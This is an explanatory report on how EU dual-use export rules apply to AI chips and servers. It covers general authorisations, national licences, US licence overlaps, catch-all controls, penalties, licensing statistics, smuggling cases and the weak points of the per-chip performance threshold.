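A rack for a data centre in Lyon would need no authorisation, because it stays in the EU and isn't on Annex IV, the sub-list of especially sensitive items. Annex IV includes code-breaking equipment, large rockets and most of the nuclear category. It doesn't include the 500-series entries, because the 2025 European Commission act that created them replaced only Annex I. The company still has to keep the documents for a transfer of listed items for three years.

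A sale inside the EU can need permission if the buyer is going to export the item. Suppose the company sells the rack to a Dutch dealer and knows that the dealer will send it on to Dubai unchanged. Article 11 lets a member state require an authorisation for that sale, unless a general or global authorisation would have covered a direct export. Without this rule, a company could avoid its own authority by selling through a dealer in another member state.

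### The general export authorisations

Annex II to the Regulation sets out eight general export authorisations (European Union, 2021). Any exporter who meets the conditions can use them, and they have no expiry date. The table shows which of them cover the four customers' countries.

| Authorisation | What it covers | Norway | India | UAE | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU001 | Almost everything in Annex I | Yes | No | No | No |
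| EU002 | Certain materials and electronics | No | No | No | No |
| EU003 | Most goods returned or replaced after repair | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU004 | Most goods sent temporarily to a trade fair | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU005 | Certain telecommunications equipment | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU006 | Certain chemicals | No | No | No | No |
| EU007 | Software and technology within a company group | No | Yes | No | No |
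| EU008 | Certain encryption products | No | Yes | No | No |

Norway needs only EU001, which also covers Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland with Liechtenstein, the United Kingdom and the United States.

EU001 applies to the 500 series, even though the EU wrote it four years before listing AI chips. It covers items in "any entry in Annex I" except those in Section I of Annex II. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), that section lists everything on Annex IV, along with uranium, pathogens, toxins and a few rocket parts, but no 500-series entry.

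The Commission did not remove the new items from EU001 when it listed them, although it could have. In its July 2026 report, it named only one act that had changed the general authorisations, the one that removed Russia in 2022. AEB mentions only changes to Annex I in the 2026 edition, but an exporter should confirm in the act itself that Annex II is unchanged.

For the Norwegian order, the company enters EU001 in the customs declaration. It must notify BAFA within 30 days after its first export under EU001, or before that export if BAFA requires it. Member states may also require registration. In Ireland, for example, exporters must register and give written notice that they intend to use a general authorisation, according to the *Union General Export Authorisation guidance* from Ireland's Department of Enterprise.

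EU001 doesn't apply if the goods go to a free zone or free warehouse in Norway, or if the company knows, or BAFA has told it, that the rack is meant for a weapon of mass destruction or for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. A customer who plans to resell is a more likely problem. Unlike the authorisation for chemicals, EU001 doesn't expressly ban re-export, but it covers only exports to the listed countries. So a company that knows its rack will only change lorries in Oslo on the way to Dubai should apply for a licence for Dubai.

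### Transfers within a company group, repairs and trade fairs

EU007 covers nearly all listed software and technology, including the 500-series entries, but no hardware. The main exceptions are Section I and anything related to hacking tools or certain surveillance equipment. EU007 can be used for exports to 16 destinations, including India, Israel, Malaysia, Singapore and South Korea. Taiwan isn't one of them, so ASML can't use it to send listed technical data to its Taiwanese subsidiary.

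The recipient must be a wholly owned subsidiary of the exporter, or a sister company with the same direct parent. Both the direct parent and the company ultimately in control must be based in the EU or an EU001 country. The group may use the files only to develop commercial products, must keep them and anything that results from them under its complete control, and must delete the recipient's copies when the work ends. The exporter also needs an internal compliance programme, meaning written procedures for checking its exports, customers and end uses. It must register, notify the authority at least 30 days before the first transfer, and report at least once a year.

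These conditions suit the Munich chip designer who gives an engineer in Bangalore access to its files, if the engineer works for a wholly owned subsidiary, but not the Finnish company that emails a server design to a factory in Malaysia. EU007 doesn't cover exports to an independent factory. Even a wholly owned factory would use the design to make servers and then ship them to customers, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement of complete control.

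Under EU003, if one of the servers in Dubai fails, the customer can return it to Dresden for repair, and the company can send it back to the same user without a new licence. This applies only within five years of the original authorisation. The repair must not improve what the server can do, so the company can't fit faster accelerators.

Under EU004, the company could take a server to a trade fair in Shanghai if it brings the server back complete and unmodified within 120 days. A developer whose AI software contains listed encryption may be able to use EU008, but only if the software uses published or commercial standards and the user can't easily change the encryption. The developer must register, and must notify the authority at least 10 days before the first export.

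### Licences from the national authority

No general authorisation covers selling the rack to India, the UAE or China. Articles 2 and 12 of the Regulation set out the remaining options.

| Type | Who can use it | What it covers | Validity | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | One exporter | One or more items for one end user or consignee | Normally up to two years | End-use statement, unless the authority waives it |
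| Global | One exporter | A type of item for one or more users or countries | Normally up to two years | Usually a compliance programme; the member state sets reporting duties |
| Large project | One exporter | A type of item for one specified project | Up to four years, or longer if the project justifies it | Those of an individual or global licence |
| National general | Any exporter established in the member state | Items and destinations that the state chooses, except those in Section I | Set by the state | Set by the state |

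For a single rack, the company needs an individual licence. If it sold racks every month to three data-centre operators in India, a global licence would save it from applying each time, though BAFA would first expect a working compliance programme. A large-project licence would suit a contract to equip one data centre over several years. National general authorisations cover lower-risk trade, such as Germany's for frequency changers, and the company should check whether any current one covers its rack before applying for a licence.

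The company can use its German licence to ship from Rotterdam or Antwerp, but it can't apply to a more lenient authority there.

### How the authority decides

The application must give complete information about the end user, the destination and the end use. For the rack, the exporter submits technical data, the contract and an end-use statement in which the customer declares where it will install the servers and how it will use them. Authorities often also ask the customer to promise not to resell the goods without permission. BAFA expects the exporter to name a member of its management who is personally responsible for export control.

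An end-use statement is only a promise by someone outside the EU, so its value depends on how well the authority can check it. A statement from a bank with its own data centre is easier to check than one from a trading company founded six months ago.

Article 15 of the Regulation, which EU Monitor reproduces, requires authorities to consider everything relevant when deciding on a licence, including regime commitments, sanctions, national foreign and security policy, the intended end use and the risk of diversion (the goods ending up with someone else). Foreign policy includes the EU's common criteria for arms exports, which cover human rights and regional stability. BAFA can therefore refuse a licence even if it believes everything the customer has told it.

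Other member states can influence the decision. If the rack is in a Rotterdam warehouse when the company applies, BAFA must consult the Dutch authority, which normally has 10 working days to object. An objection binds BAFA, and if the Dutch authority doesn't reply in time, it is treated as having consented. A member state can also ask Germany to refuse an export that might harm that state's essential security interests. Germany must then consult it, but may still grant the licence.

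BAFA must also check whether another member state has refused an "essentially identical" sale, meaning a sale of very similar goods to the same end user or consignee. If France has refused the sale of a comparable server to the same firm in Dubai, BAFA must consult the French authority. BAFA may still approve the sale, but it must explain its decision to the other member states and the Commission.

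A refusal by BAFA goes into the same system. The refusal stays valid until Germany revokes it, and Germany has to review it at least every three years. BAFA can also suspend or revoke a licence it has already granted.

The Regulation leaves the deadline for deciding on an application to national law or practice, and it has no appeal procedure. In Germany, a company can file an objection with BAFA within a month of a refusal and then go to the administrative court. If BAFA hasn't decided after three months and has no good reason for the delay, the company can sue for a decision. Refusals based on foreign policy are difficult to overturn because courts give the government wide discretion in that area.

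The Netherlands can stop even a licensed rack at the border and consult BAFA if Dutch customs suspect that BAFA granted the licence without knowing something important. The Netherlands must release the rack if BAFA stands by the licence or doesn't reply within 10 working days. In exceptional cases, BAFA can have this deadline extended to 30 working days.

### When a US licence is needed too

US export rules can apply to goods that have never been in the United States. They cover American-made goods wherever they are, foreign products with more than a certain share of controlled American parts, and some foreign products made with American technology. The H100 is an American design made partly with American tools, and it remains subject to these rules when it is built into a German server.

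Under the US rules dating from October 2023, chips as powerful as the H100 need a licence for China and many other countries, including the UAE, but not for Norway or India. The requirement also depends on where the buyer is headquartered, so the Indian order would need a US licence if the customer's parent company were Chinese. Washington has changed its policy on AI chips several times, so the company should check the rules again shortly before shipping.

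The company needs both the German and the US licence. The two governments decide independently, so BAFA may approve a sale that the US government refuses, or the reverse. If the company ignored the US requirement, it could be prosecuted in the United States and lose its supply of Nvidia chips. For a server maker, losing that supply may be the more serious threat.

### The four orders compared

| Destination | EU authorisation | Main documents | US licence for the H100? | Likely difficulty |
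|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | EU001 | Customs declaration naming EU001; notice of first use | Normally no | Resale outside the EU001 countries |
| India | Individual licence | Application, technical data, contract, end-use statement | Normally no | Links to nuclear or missile work |
| UAE | Individual licence | As for India, plus the US licence | Yes | Diversion |
| China | Individual licence | As for India, plus the US licence | Yes | Military use |

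India has nuclear weapons and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The rack's servers also fall under 4A003, the older computer entry, and would be useful for simulating weapons. So BAFA will want to know who else uses the customer's data centre. A cloud provider that serves online shops should find that question easier to answer than a research institute that works with the Indian defence ministry.

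The UAE is a large re-export hub, and the rack could leave again within days of arriving, so documents about the destination help most. Examples are a lease for the data centre, its power supply contract and an agreement to let the seller inspect the installed servers. A free-zone buyer that has no data centre will have trouble producing any of them.

For a sale to China, BAFA may know exactly where the rack is going but be unable to tell what it will be used for, because a university or cloud company can run civilian and military work on the same servers and the two look the same from outside. The EU has no published rule requiring authorities to refuse such sales, so the outcome depends on German policy as well as on the customer. The H100 is below both limits in the January 2026 US rule, so a US application may get case-by-case review if it meets the rule's other conditions.

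The Indian, Emirati and Chinese contracts probably also need a clause prohibiting re-export to Russia. EU sanctions require exporters of many electronic goods to put one in their contracts with buyers outside a group of partner countries that includes Norway.

### Catch-all controls for items below the thresholds

The Dresden company also sells a server with eight A100s, which is best treated as unlisted under the 2025 text. It can normally send this server to any of the four countries without an EU authorisation. (The A100 is above the US threshold, so the UAE and China still require an American licence.) The catch-all control in Article 4 is the main exception. It applies to three kinds of use:

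- nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles that can deliver them
- a "military end-use" in a country under an arms embargo
- parts for military goods that someone exported from the EU illegally

Article 4 defines military end-use narrowly, as building an item into military goods, using production, test or analytical equipment to develop, make or maintain such goods, or using unfinished products in an arms factory. An army's use of the A100 server to sort its drone footage would not clearly fall under any of these, although a missile designer's use of it might.

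It is also unclear whether China counts as a country under an arms embargo. EU leaders announced an embargo in June 1989, after the Tiananmen Square massacre, but only in a political declaration. Article 2 of the Regulation covers embargoes based on a Council decision or common position, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding UN Security Council resolution. Read literally, it excludes the 1989 declaration. An exporter who learns of a military use in China should ask the authority instead of relying on this reading.

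If BAFA informs the exporter that the server may be for one of these uses, the exporter needs a licence. If the exporter finds out by itself that the server is intended for such a use, it must notify BAFA, which decides whether to require a licence. The exporter should hold the shipment until BAFA decides.

The rules on suspicion alone differ across the EU. According to the European Commission's information note of May 2026, 15 member states, along with Flanders and Wallonia, require a licence if the exporter has grounds for suspecting one of these uses. The 15 include Finland, Italy and Sweden, but not Germany, France or the Netherlands. So a Finnish company whose customer leaves something unexplained may need a licence where the Dresden company doesn't. A German exporter still takes a risk if it ignores obvious warning signs, because a court may conclude that it knew about the use.

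Article 5 works in a similar way for unlisted cyber-surveillance items, which are specially designed to monitor people covertly through data from information and telecommunication systems. It applies if the items may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An ordinary AI server isn't specially designed for covert monitoring, but a program that searches intercepted messages for dissidents could be. The exporter's duty to notify depends on what its own checks of the customer reveal. Nine member states and the two Belgian regions also require a licence if the exporter suspects such a use.

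Authorities have one more option for unlisted goods, Article 10, which lets them act on another member state's national list.

### Brokering, transit and technical assistance

If the Dresden company arranges for a Taiwanese firm to sell H100 servers directly to a buyer in Dubai, it is acting as a broker. It then needs an authorisation only if BAFA has warned it of a possible Article 4 use. If the company already knows of such a use, it must notify BAFA. Companies that only provide freight or insurance for the deal are not brokers.

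The rules for technical assistance are similar. An engineer who flies to Dubai to install the licensed rack needs no separate authorisation if she does only what the installation requires. Technical assistance to customers in the EU001 countries is exempt altogether.

For goods in transit to an Article 4 use, the authority can act without warning anyone first.

The rules on brokering, transit and technical assistance apply to listed items, and member states may extend them to unlisted ones. According to the Commission's note, 15 states have done so for brokering, 16 states and the two Belgian regions for transit, and six states and Flanders for technical assistance. Germany has not done so for any of the three.

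### What goes wrong, and the penalties

A classification that was correct when made can become outdated when the list changes. For example, if a company recorded a chip as unlisted in October 2026 and one of the paragraphs added on 20 November now covers it, the company's software will keep reporting the chip to customs as unlisted until someone repeats the check. Customs may notice the error when the product's customs code appears in the updated correlation table, or auditors may find it years later. Exporters must keep records for at least five years after the end of the year of export, so an audit may uncover many unlicensed shipments.

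File transfers are harder to detect because they involve no customs declaration. A company can export listed technology without any record of it when an engineer shares a folder with a supplier in India. Such cases may emerge in an audit, through a complaint by a former employee, or when the company prepares its first annual report under EU007 and can't say what it sent. Some transfers are deliberate. In July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced a former ASML engineer to three years in prison for passing chipmaking information to Russia in breach of sanctions.

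A false end user may deceive the exporter as well as the authority. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, had gone on to Malaysia. Diversion can come to light when someone in the wrong country gives the manufacturer a serial number to request a repair. An exporter that kept its end-use statement and a record of its checks can much more easily show that it was deceived.

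Article 25 requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" but leaves the amounts to the member states. In Germany, deliberately exporting a listed item without a licence carries up to five years in prison, and more in aggravated cases, such as working for a foreign intelligence service. Negligence can bring a fine of up to €500,000. German law exempts companies that find and report certain minor negligent mistakes themselves, but the exemption doesn't cover exporting without a licence. In the Netherlands, the maximum for a deliberate offence is six years in prison.

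A 2024 EU directive requires member states to treat sanctions breaches involving listed dual-use items as crimes, even when they result from serious negligence. Even before a court has ruled, a national authority can bar a company from using the general export authorisations if it reasonably suspects that the company can't comply with the rules. The Dresden company would then need a licence even to export to Norway. Ireland's Department of Enterprise warns exporters that member states share the names of barred companies.

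## How well the list works for AI hardware

A control list for AI hardware should stop dangerous exports without delaying harmless ones, and it should treat exporters the same in every member state. There is little public evidence on whether Annex I does this, because it has had a performance test for AI chips only since November 2025 and the newest EU licensing statistics cover 2024.

### What the licensing figures cover

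Member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use trade in 2024, up from €71 billion in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026). That was 3% of the EU's goods exports. Member states refused 487 transactions.

| 2024 | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of EU general authorisations | 89,388 | €9 billion |
| Uses of national general authorisations | 23,406 | About €1 billion |
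| Individual licences | 18,549 | €24 billion |
| Global licences and all other types | 2,127 | About €44 billion, of which global licences €36.5 billion |
| Refusals | 487 | €0.2 billion |

The Commission compares the refusals with all EU goods exports, of which they make up 0.01% by value. Comparing them with individual licences is more useful, because the authority examines a particular sale for each of those. If all 487 refusals concerned individual applications, the authorities refused about 2.6% of those applications. This rate doesn't show how strict the authorities are, because they may approve too readily, or companies may not apply when they expect a refusal.

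About 85% of the transactions used a general authorisation, so those exporters didn't have to wait for a decision. But a company selling an AI server to India or the United Arab Emirates does have to wait, and the Commission's report has no figures on how long authorities take to decide. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much the list delays lawful sales.

Chipmaking equipment is probably the EU's most important export for AI, but most of it does not appear in these statistics. It makes up 9% of the value of individual and general authorisations, or about €3.8 billion. General authorisations, which mostly cover exports to close partners such as the United States, account for €3.2 billion of that, leaving only about €0.6 billion for individual licences to the rest of the world. Yet ASML alone sold about €28 billion of machines and services in 2024, and its two largest markets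 were China and South Korea.

Most of the listed machines for South Korea and Taiwan probably left under global licences. The Commission doesn't break down the value of global licences by item or destination, partly because many have only an estimated or open-ended value. The Dutch controls on immersion machines were still purely national in 2024, so licences for those machines presumably went into the category "other/non-listed items".

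The remaining figures are incomplete because not every member state supplied data for every type of authorisation. The Commission puts individual export licences at €24 billion, but its breakdown by type of item implies a total of about €34 billion. The second figure is higher partly because it includes brokering, transit and transfers within the EU, and perhaps also because it counts a licence for several kinds of goods more than once.

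No figures are available yet for the 500-series entries. The 2025 statistics will cover them for only the last 47 days of the year, when they were in force. The Commission finished its report on 2024 in late June 2026, so at the same pace the first full year of figures on AI chips would appear in mid-2028. Even then they may be hard to pick out, because the Commission groups more than 1,800 listed items into 52 types. *EU dual-use goods exporters asked for input on review of export control* (Yang, 2026) reports that the Commission wants member states to supply better data sooner.

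### Diversion and enforcement

The best-known AI chip smuggling cases run through Asia. In March 2026 US prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. They accuse him of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia, and he has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identifies the unnamed company in the case as a Bangkok firm behind much of Thailand's national AI effort.

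In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including Nvidia and Supermicro staff, over the alleged export of 130 servers with B300 chips (Stan, *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, 2026). Two months later, Malaysia intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of AI servers that was travelling between two Asian countries and had been declared as electrical components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Malaysia had introduced its own permits for US-origin AI chips only the year before, under American pressure.

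No publicly known prosecution appears to involve listed AI chips diverted through the EU. In the closest case, Dutch investigators arrested a man on suspicion of exporting $24 million of motherboards and graphics cards to Russia, according to Duane Morris' *Company And Director Suspected Of Exporting Computing Equipment To Russia* (2025). The goods allegedly went through Hong Kong, the UAE and Cyprus, an EU member. But this is a sanctions case from before the EU listed AI chips, and ordinary graphics cards fall well below the current threshold.

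The lack of cases is weak evidence that no chips are being smuggled out of the EU. The chip entry is only a year old, and investigations often take longer than that. Smugglers may also prefer Asian routes simply because the factories and the buyers are there.

The member states reported 270 infringements across all dual-use goods in 2024, up from 192 the year before, and imposed 144 penalties, up from 122. They carried out 1,353 audits and had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff administering the controls. The rise in infringements could mean more breaches or better detection, and the totals don't separate chip cases from the rest.

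In November 2026 Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič called the EU's controls "effective" and said there was "no leakage", Euronews reported. He was responding to a US bill that could restrict ASML's sales to China. dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) reports that the EU warned the US against coercive measures while supporting its security aim. "No leakage" can't be true of all dual-use exports, given the 270 infringements. It is more plausible for complete lithography machines, which are enormous, few in number and dependent on ASML's engineers. Know-how is much easier to move, as the Rotterdam conviction of a former ASML engineer showed.

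### What the chip entry adds to US rules

Most leading AI chips sold to customers outside the EU never pass through it. The EU list entry covers only chips exported by European resellers, server builders or data centres, including used hardware being resold. It also covers the design data of European chip developers.

Some of this was under control already. A server with eight H100s was listed before November 2025 because of its 64-bit performance, and with the lower weighting even four are enough:

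4 × 67 × 0.3 = 80 Weighted TeraFLOPS

Because the limit is 70, the new entries mostly added single H100 cards, servers with up to three of them, and the newer B300 servers, whose 64-bit performance is very low.

US export rules already applied to nearly all these products, but the EU entry covers more destinations. Under the October 2023 US rules, an H100 normally needs no US licence for India or Brazil, whereas the EU requires an authorisation for both. The EU entry also gives European customs officers and prosecutors a law of their own to enforce. Before it existed, a Dutch dealer who sent H100 cards from Rotterdam to Dubai would normally have broken only US rules, which US prosecutors can't easily enforce against someone in the Netherlands.

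The third difference is that a European authority can refuse a sale that the US approves. This has mattered more since January 2026, when the US became more willing to license chips such as the H200 for China.

The US goes further than the EU on rented computing, with a new rule that has no counterpart in Annex I. Euronews' *US clamps down on chip 'loophole' in foreign access to advanced chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department rule is aimed at foreign remote access to chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell series, which includes the B200.

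### A fixed limit and faster chips

Nvidia, AMD and Intel had released three chip models with a Total Processing Performance (TPP) above 6,000 by the end of 2022, and at least 15 by the end of 2025.

| Manufacturer | Above 6,000 by the end of 2022 | Added by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | H100 | H200, B200, B300, RTX 5090, RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell |
| AMD | MI250X | MI300A, MI300X, MI325X, MI350X, MI355X |
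| Intel | Gaudi 2 | Gaudi 3, Data Center GPU Max 1550 |

The count uses the manufacturers' peak rates and includes each model name once. It leaves out Nvidia's versions for China, the chips that Google and Amazon keep for their own data centres, and chips from smaller manufacturers, so the full number is higher.

In 2022 a limit of 6,000 would have covered only a few data-centre products. By the time the EU adopted it in 2025, it also covered a gaming card and a workstation card. The fastest chips were by then far above the limit, with the H100 at 2.6 times and the B300, measured at 4 bits, at more than eight times.

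If the limit stays the same, ordinary products will keep crossing it. The RTX 5080 gaming card, at about 3,600, would need to be two-thirds faster to reach it. If such cards crossed the limit, authorities would spend more time on licences for gaming PCs, and shops would need permission for sales that nobody considers a risk.

Still, a good argument for leaving the threshold unchanged is that an H100 is as useful to a missile designer today as it was in 2022, even though faster chips now exist. Supply from elsewhere does weaken the control. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about twice the threshold performance by most estimates, so refusing to sell a Chinese buyer a chip with a TPP of 7,000 may achieve little, except to the extent that Huawei can't make enough of its own.

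Wassenaar members have dealt with this problem before by repeatedly raising their limit for computers, from 0.75 Weighted TeraFLOPS in 2006 to 70. Each increase required consensus. The Commission bases the AI chip entry on commitments made by the EU's member states, so it would probably need their agreement to relax the limit. A government that wants to look firm on China has little reason to ask for a looser limit.

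A sensible compromise would be to keep the threshold at 6,000 for data-centre chips and raise it for consumer products. The US has a similar exemption, but only below a TPP of 4,800. The drawback of looser rules for consumer products is that buyers also put gaming cards into servers.

### Large clusters of unlisted chips

The test assesses each chip separately, but developers train large AI models on thousands of chips working together. Meta trained its Llama 2 models, released in 2023, on A100s, which are best treated as unlisted under the 2025 text.

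Suppose a buyer outside the EU acquires 10,000 A100s. Each can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40% of that in practice:

10,000 × 312 trillion × 0.4 = about 1.25 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second

At that rate, the cluster would need about 93 days to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the amount of training computation above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. So under the TPP test, a European dealer could supply the hardware to train such a model without an authorisation, but would need one to export a single H100.

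The comparison makes the older chips look slightly better than they are. About 3,150 H100s have the same combined TPP as the 10,000 A100s, and they take up less space, use less electricity and spend less time passing data to each other. The A100s would also fill 1,250 servers, and any dealer would notice an order of that size.

Newer chips below the limit are a more serious problem. Nvidia's H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, but it moves data to and from memory faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350. When a trained model is answering users, memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. TPP doesn't measure memory speed, so it can badly understate how useful a chip is for running models.

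The EU has reasons to keep a simple per-chip limit. An exporter can calculate a chip's TPP from a data sheet in minutes, and a customs officer can check the result. A limit on total computing power would depend on what the buyer already owns and is ordering elsewhere, which the exporter usually can't find out. Buyers could also evade it by splitting an order among several dealers. The American density condition avoids these problems but requires the chip's area, which manufacturers don't always publish.

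A limit on memory bandwidth would be the easiest improvement, because most data sheets list the figure. The EU could also require exporters to notify their national authority of very large orders for chips just under the threshold. Buyers could still split their orders, but the authorities would have a chance to spot the pattern. At present, authorities can use the catch-all controls for such orders mainly where there is a link to weapons or a military end-use.

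### One list and 27 authorities

All EU member states use the same Annex I, but outsiders can't check whether their authorities apply it the same way. Member states share their refusals with each other through a secure system and don't publish individual decisions, so there is no public example of two authorities deciding differently on the same AI server and buyer.

The indirect evidence points to differences between member states. According to the European Commission, their experts were still discussing the definition of "exporter", the rules on technical assistance and the treatment of goods brought temporarily into the EU in 2024. These are basic matters, and the Regulation had already been in force for three years. The Commission also acknowledges that practices on global licences vary. Rules on suspicious customers differ too, according to *Information on measures adopted by Member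 States* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). National control lists also differ.

A company group with subsidiaries in two member states can choose which one signs the contract, and therefore which authority decides on the export. The rule against undercutting doesn't prevent this, because it applies only after an authority has refused a sale. The group would have to give the chosen subsidiary real power over the export, but a large server dealer could do that without much difficulty.

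The Commission's White Paper of January 2024 proposed a forum for senior officials and a mechanism for coordinating new national lists. A recommendation followed in 2025, under which member states can voluntarily exchange information about their national lists. Both measures leave licensing decisions with the member states.

Central licensing would go much further. One EU office could employ specialists in chip design, which is difficult for small authorities when 415 staff are spread over 27 countries, an average of 15 each. It would also end any attempts by exporters to choose the most lenient authority. But under Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State", and governments can rely on that to keep licensing for themselves. They also have a practical objection, because much of what an authority knows about a suspicious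 buyer comes from its own intelligence service, which may not want to share it with an EU office. The Dutch government, which knows ASML's machines best, would also be giving up control over licensing them.

Classification is a better candidate for centralisation than licensing because whether an A100 meets the entry is a technical question with one right answer and involves no foreign policy. Under EU customs law, a company can already get a ruling on a product's tariff code from one member state, and customs authorities in all the others must follow it. Annex I has no equivalent, so BAFA's opinion that a card is unlisted does not bind the French authorities. A shared ruling would help exporters most where the text is unclear, as with the mistaken example in the chip entry.

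### The evaluation of the Regulation

The Regulation requires the Commission to evaluate it and report the findings between September 2026 and September 2028. *EU Dual-Use Regulation 2026–2028 Evaluation Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes this window for Japanese companies. Separate surveys for businesses and for researchers closed in September 2026. The public consultation closed a month later, and the Commission has not yet reported its findings.

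The evaluation covers the whole Regulation, with special attention to cyber-surveillance. It assesses whether the rules have helped prevent proliferation and protect human rights, and whether they have avoided unnecessary burdens on lawful trade. It also examines fair competition within the single market and the effect on innovation and international research, according to the Finnish Foreign Ministry's *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*. AI chips aren't a separate topic, but all these questions apply to them.

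Participation in such exercises can be low. The White Paper's consultation drew 23 replies in almost three months. With so few replies, a few large companies or associations can easily dominate, although the separate survey for researchers should help.

Industry has a strong case for more predictable licensing, since a server maker can adapt to a strict rule more easily than to an unknown waiting time or a different answer in each country. The case for looser thresholds is weaker because nobody has published figures on how many harmless sales the chip entry delays. Researchers who design chips with companies mostly need clearer boundaries for the research exceptions and would gain little from a higher TPP limit.

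Governments want both common rules and national decisions, which are hard to combine. The evaluation could at least show how serious the drawbacks are, if the Commission collects waiting times and refusal rates from each authority. The Commission could also make AI chips a separate type of item in the annual statistics without changing the Regulation, because the 52 existing types come from guidelines it agreed with the member states in January 2024. They can revise those guidelines in time for the 2026 figures.
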